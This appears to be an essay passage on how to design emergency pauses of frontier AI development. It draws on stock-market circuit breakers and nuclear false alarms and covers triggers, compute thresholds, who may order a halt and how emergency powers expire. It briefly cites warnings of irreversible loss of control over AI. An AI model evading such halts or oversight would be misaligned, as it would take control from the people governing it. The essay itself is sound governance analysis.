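Knight could switch off its own computers without anyone's consent, but this central control alone didn't make it respond quickly. Its engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A federal rule had required brokers to have automatic limits for over a year, and Knight's chief executive believed the firm complied when he signed its annual certificate. The exchanges, by contrast, take part in annual tests of the market-wide halt.

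### Why nobody should automate a missile launch

Automatic responses can also be disastrous. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, but a system that fired automatically on a satellite warning could have started a nuclear war.

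In November 1979, data from a training scenario got into American warning computers and produced what looked like a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked with radar and satellite stations and found within minutes that nothing was coming.

If the Chicago pause had been a mistake, the harm would have been five seconds of lost trading, but an automatic launch on a false alarm could have killed millions of people. An automatic response to an AI danger should therefore be reversible, such as stopping a training run after saving its latest checkpoint. People should still make the decision when an action is irreversible, such as destroying the only copy of a model or attacking a rival's data center. Shutting down a model that hospitals depend on is only partly reversible, because the model can return the next day but some patients may not recover.

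### What would set off a halt

AI has no universally accepted measure like a share price. Developers have instead written "if-then commitments." For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add security and restrict access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In one developer's framework, the highest level of risk means "stop development."

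Some of these promises are too vague to work as triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one developer for promising to pause "when necessary" without deciding in advance what would make it necessary. The industry also lacks a common trigger. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established."

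Some proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, because computing power is easier to measure than danger. But such a limit becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it might take between about 1,700 and 33,000 a year from now. Faster research would make the limit outdated sooner, so someone would have to keep lowering it, much as the exchanges had to reset their thresholds.

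Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier development, also explains why a trigger should act before training finishes. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Once the model exists, no government can be sure every copy is gone. A halt during training has to cover a few large data centers, but a later one might have to cover almost any small cluster of chips.

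Governments also need the means to carry out a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this an "Off Switch" and argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to order one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "pause button" that would combine controls on chips, a system for tracing them and a regulator that can enforce limits.

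### Let several actors pause, and let a rule decide what follows

Pluralist checks and a central rule can work together. Any of several named actors, such as a developer's engineers, an inspector in the laboratory or a state agency, could order a pause of perhaps three days. A rule written beforehand would specify who must be told, which tests the model must pass and when the pause ends. A court would review the order afterwards. Anthropic had no such rule in June 2026, when Commerce took 18 days to lift its controls. California's proposal includes court review, but the state could act only if the developer had failed to.

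In the earlier made-up comparison, the first of five actors responded after two days on average, a central authority after ten, and the last of the five after about 23. If AI capability doubled every 120 days, it would grow by 1%, 6% and 14% over those waits. If it doubled every ten days, it would grow to 1.15, 2 and almost 5 times its starting level.

Stock exchanges already use part of this design. They adopted a common trading halt under SEC supervision, and each exchange carries it out without waiting for an official. After a halt, the exchanges have six months to send regulators a joint analysis, according to an SEC release. The halt depends on the S&P 500, which a single company calculates, so the MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate body calculate it independently as a backup. An AI trigger that depended on one laboratory's test would need a backup for the same reason.

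Letting many people order a pause invites false alarms and abuse. Five rivals could stop a model for 15 days by taking turns. The stock market allows only one 7% halt and one 13% halt per day. Similarly, anyone who ordered a pause could lose the right to order another until a court had reviewed the first.

A pause that binds only one developer also leaves its rivals free to continue. In two weeks, they would gain about 8% with a 120-day doubling time, but about 160% with a ten-day doubling time. This is the strongest reason for centralizing the second part of the design. Once a serious danger appears in one laboratory, the rule could require every developer doing similar work to stop and check.

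### When emergency powers should end

Mixed designs still need someone with the power to extend a pause. The Cato Institute argues that legislators should limit such powers before an emergency. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to cover almost any man-made threat and let a governor suspend regulations or take private property.

Its proposals start with an objective trigger. Before making a declaration, a governor would need verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's unexamined warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI.

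During the Covid-19 pandemic, limits on emergency powers came late. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The Cato Institute thinks that reforms made after the powers had been used were needlessly partisan.

Cato answers the objection about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. That holds if the independent findings are ready, but METR needed 16 weeks to publish its review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. Requiring less proof for a shorter stop would reduce the problem. For example, an engineer's warning could justify a three-day stop, while a three-month stop would require independent findings.

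Expiry also has a drawback, because if legislators can't agree, the halt ends whether or not the danger has passed. But a halt with no end date would give up the benefits of AI indefinitely, so Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that countries should plan the exit when they design the agreement.

### Mistakes that outlast the emergency

Fast progress makes an abusive order harder to reverse. Suppose a government halts every private laboratory but lets its own project continue, and a court needs 90 days to overturn the order. If AI capabilities doubled every 120 days, the government's models would be 1.7 times as capable as everyone else's when the court ruled. If capabilities doubled every ten days, the government's models would be 512 times as capable, and the government might be able to ignore the court. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence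 explosion?* lists severe erosion of the checks between branches of government among the extreme risks. An honest mistake could also have lasting effects if a country stopped its own developers over a false alarm and could never catch up with a rival that took the lead.

Supporters of strong emergency powers can reply that losing control of an AI may also be permanent. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, warned in September of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Barnett considers the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies reversible. His list covers only how governments could lose the ability to restrain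 AI, not how they could abuse it.

The need to respond to faster AI progress justifies a power to stop development quickly, but it doesn't justify exempting the government's own project. An uncontrolled model would be just as dangerous in a state laboratory, and a halt that covers the state's project also prevents the government from using the emergency to get ahead.
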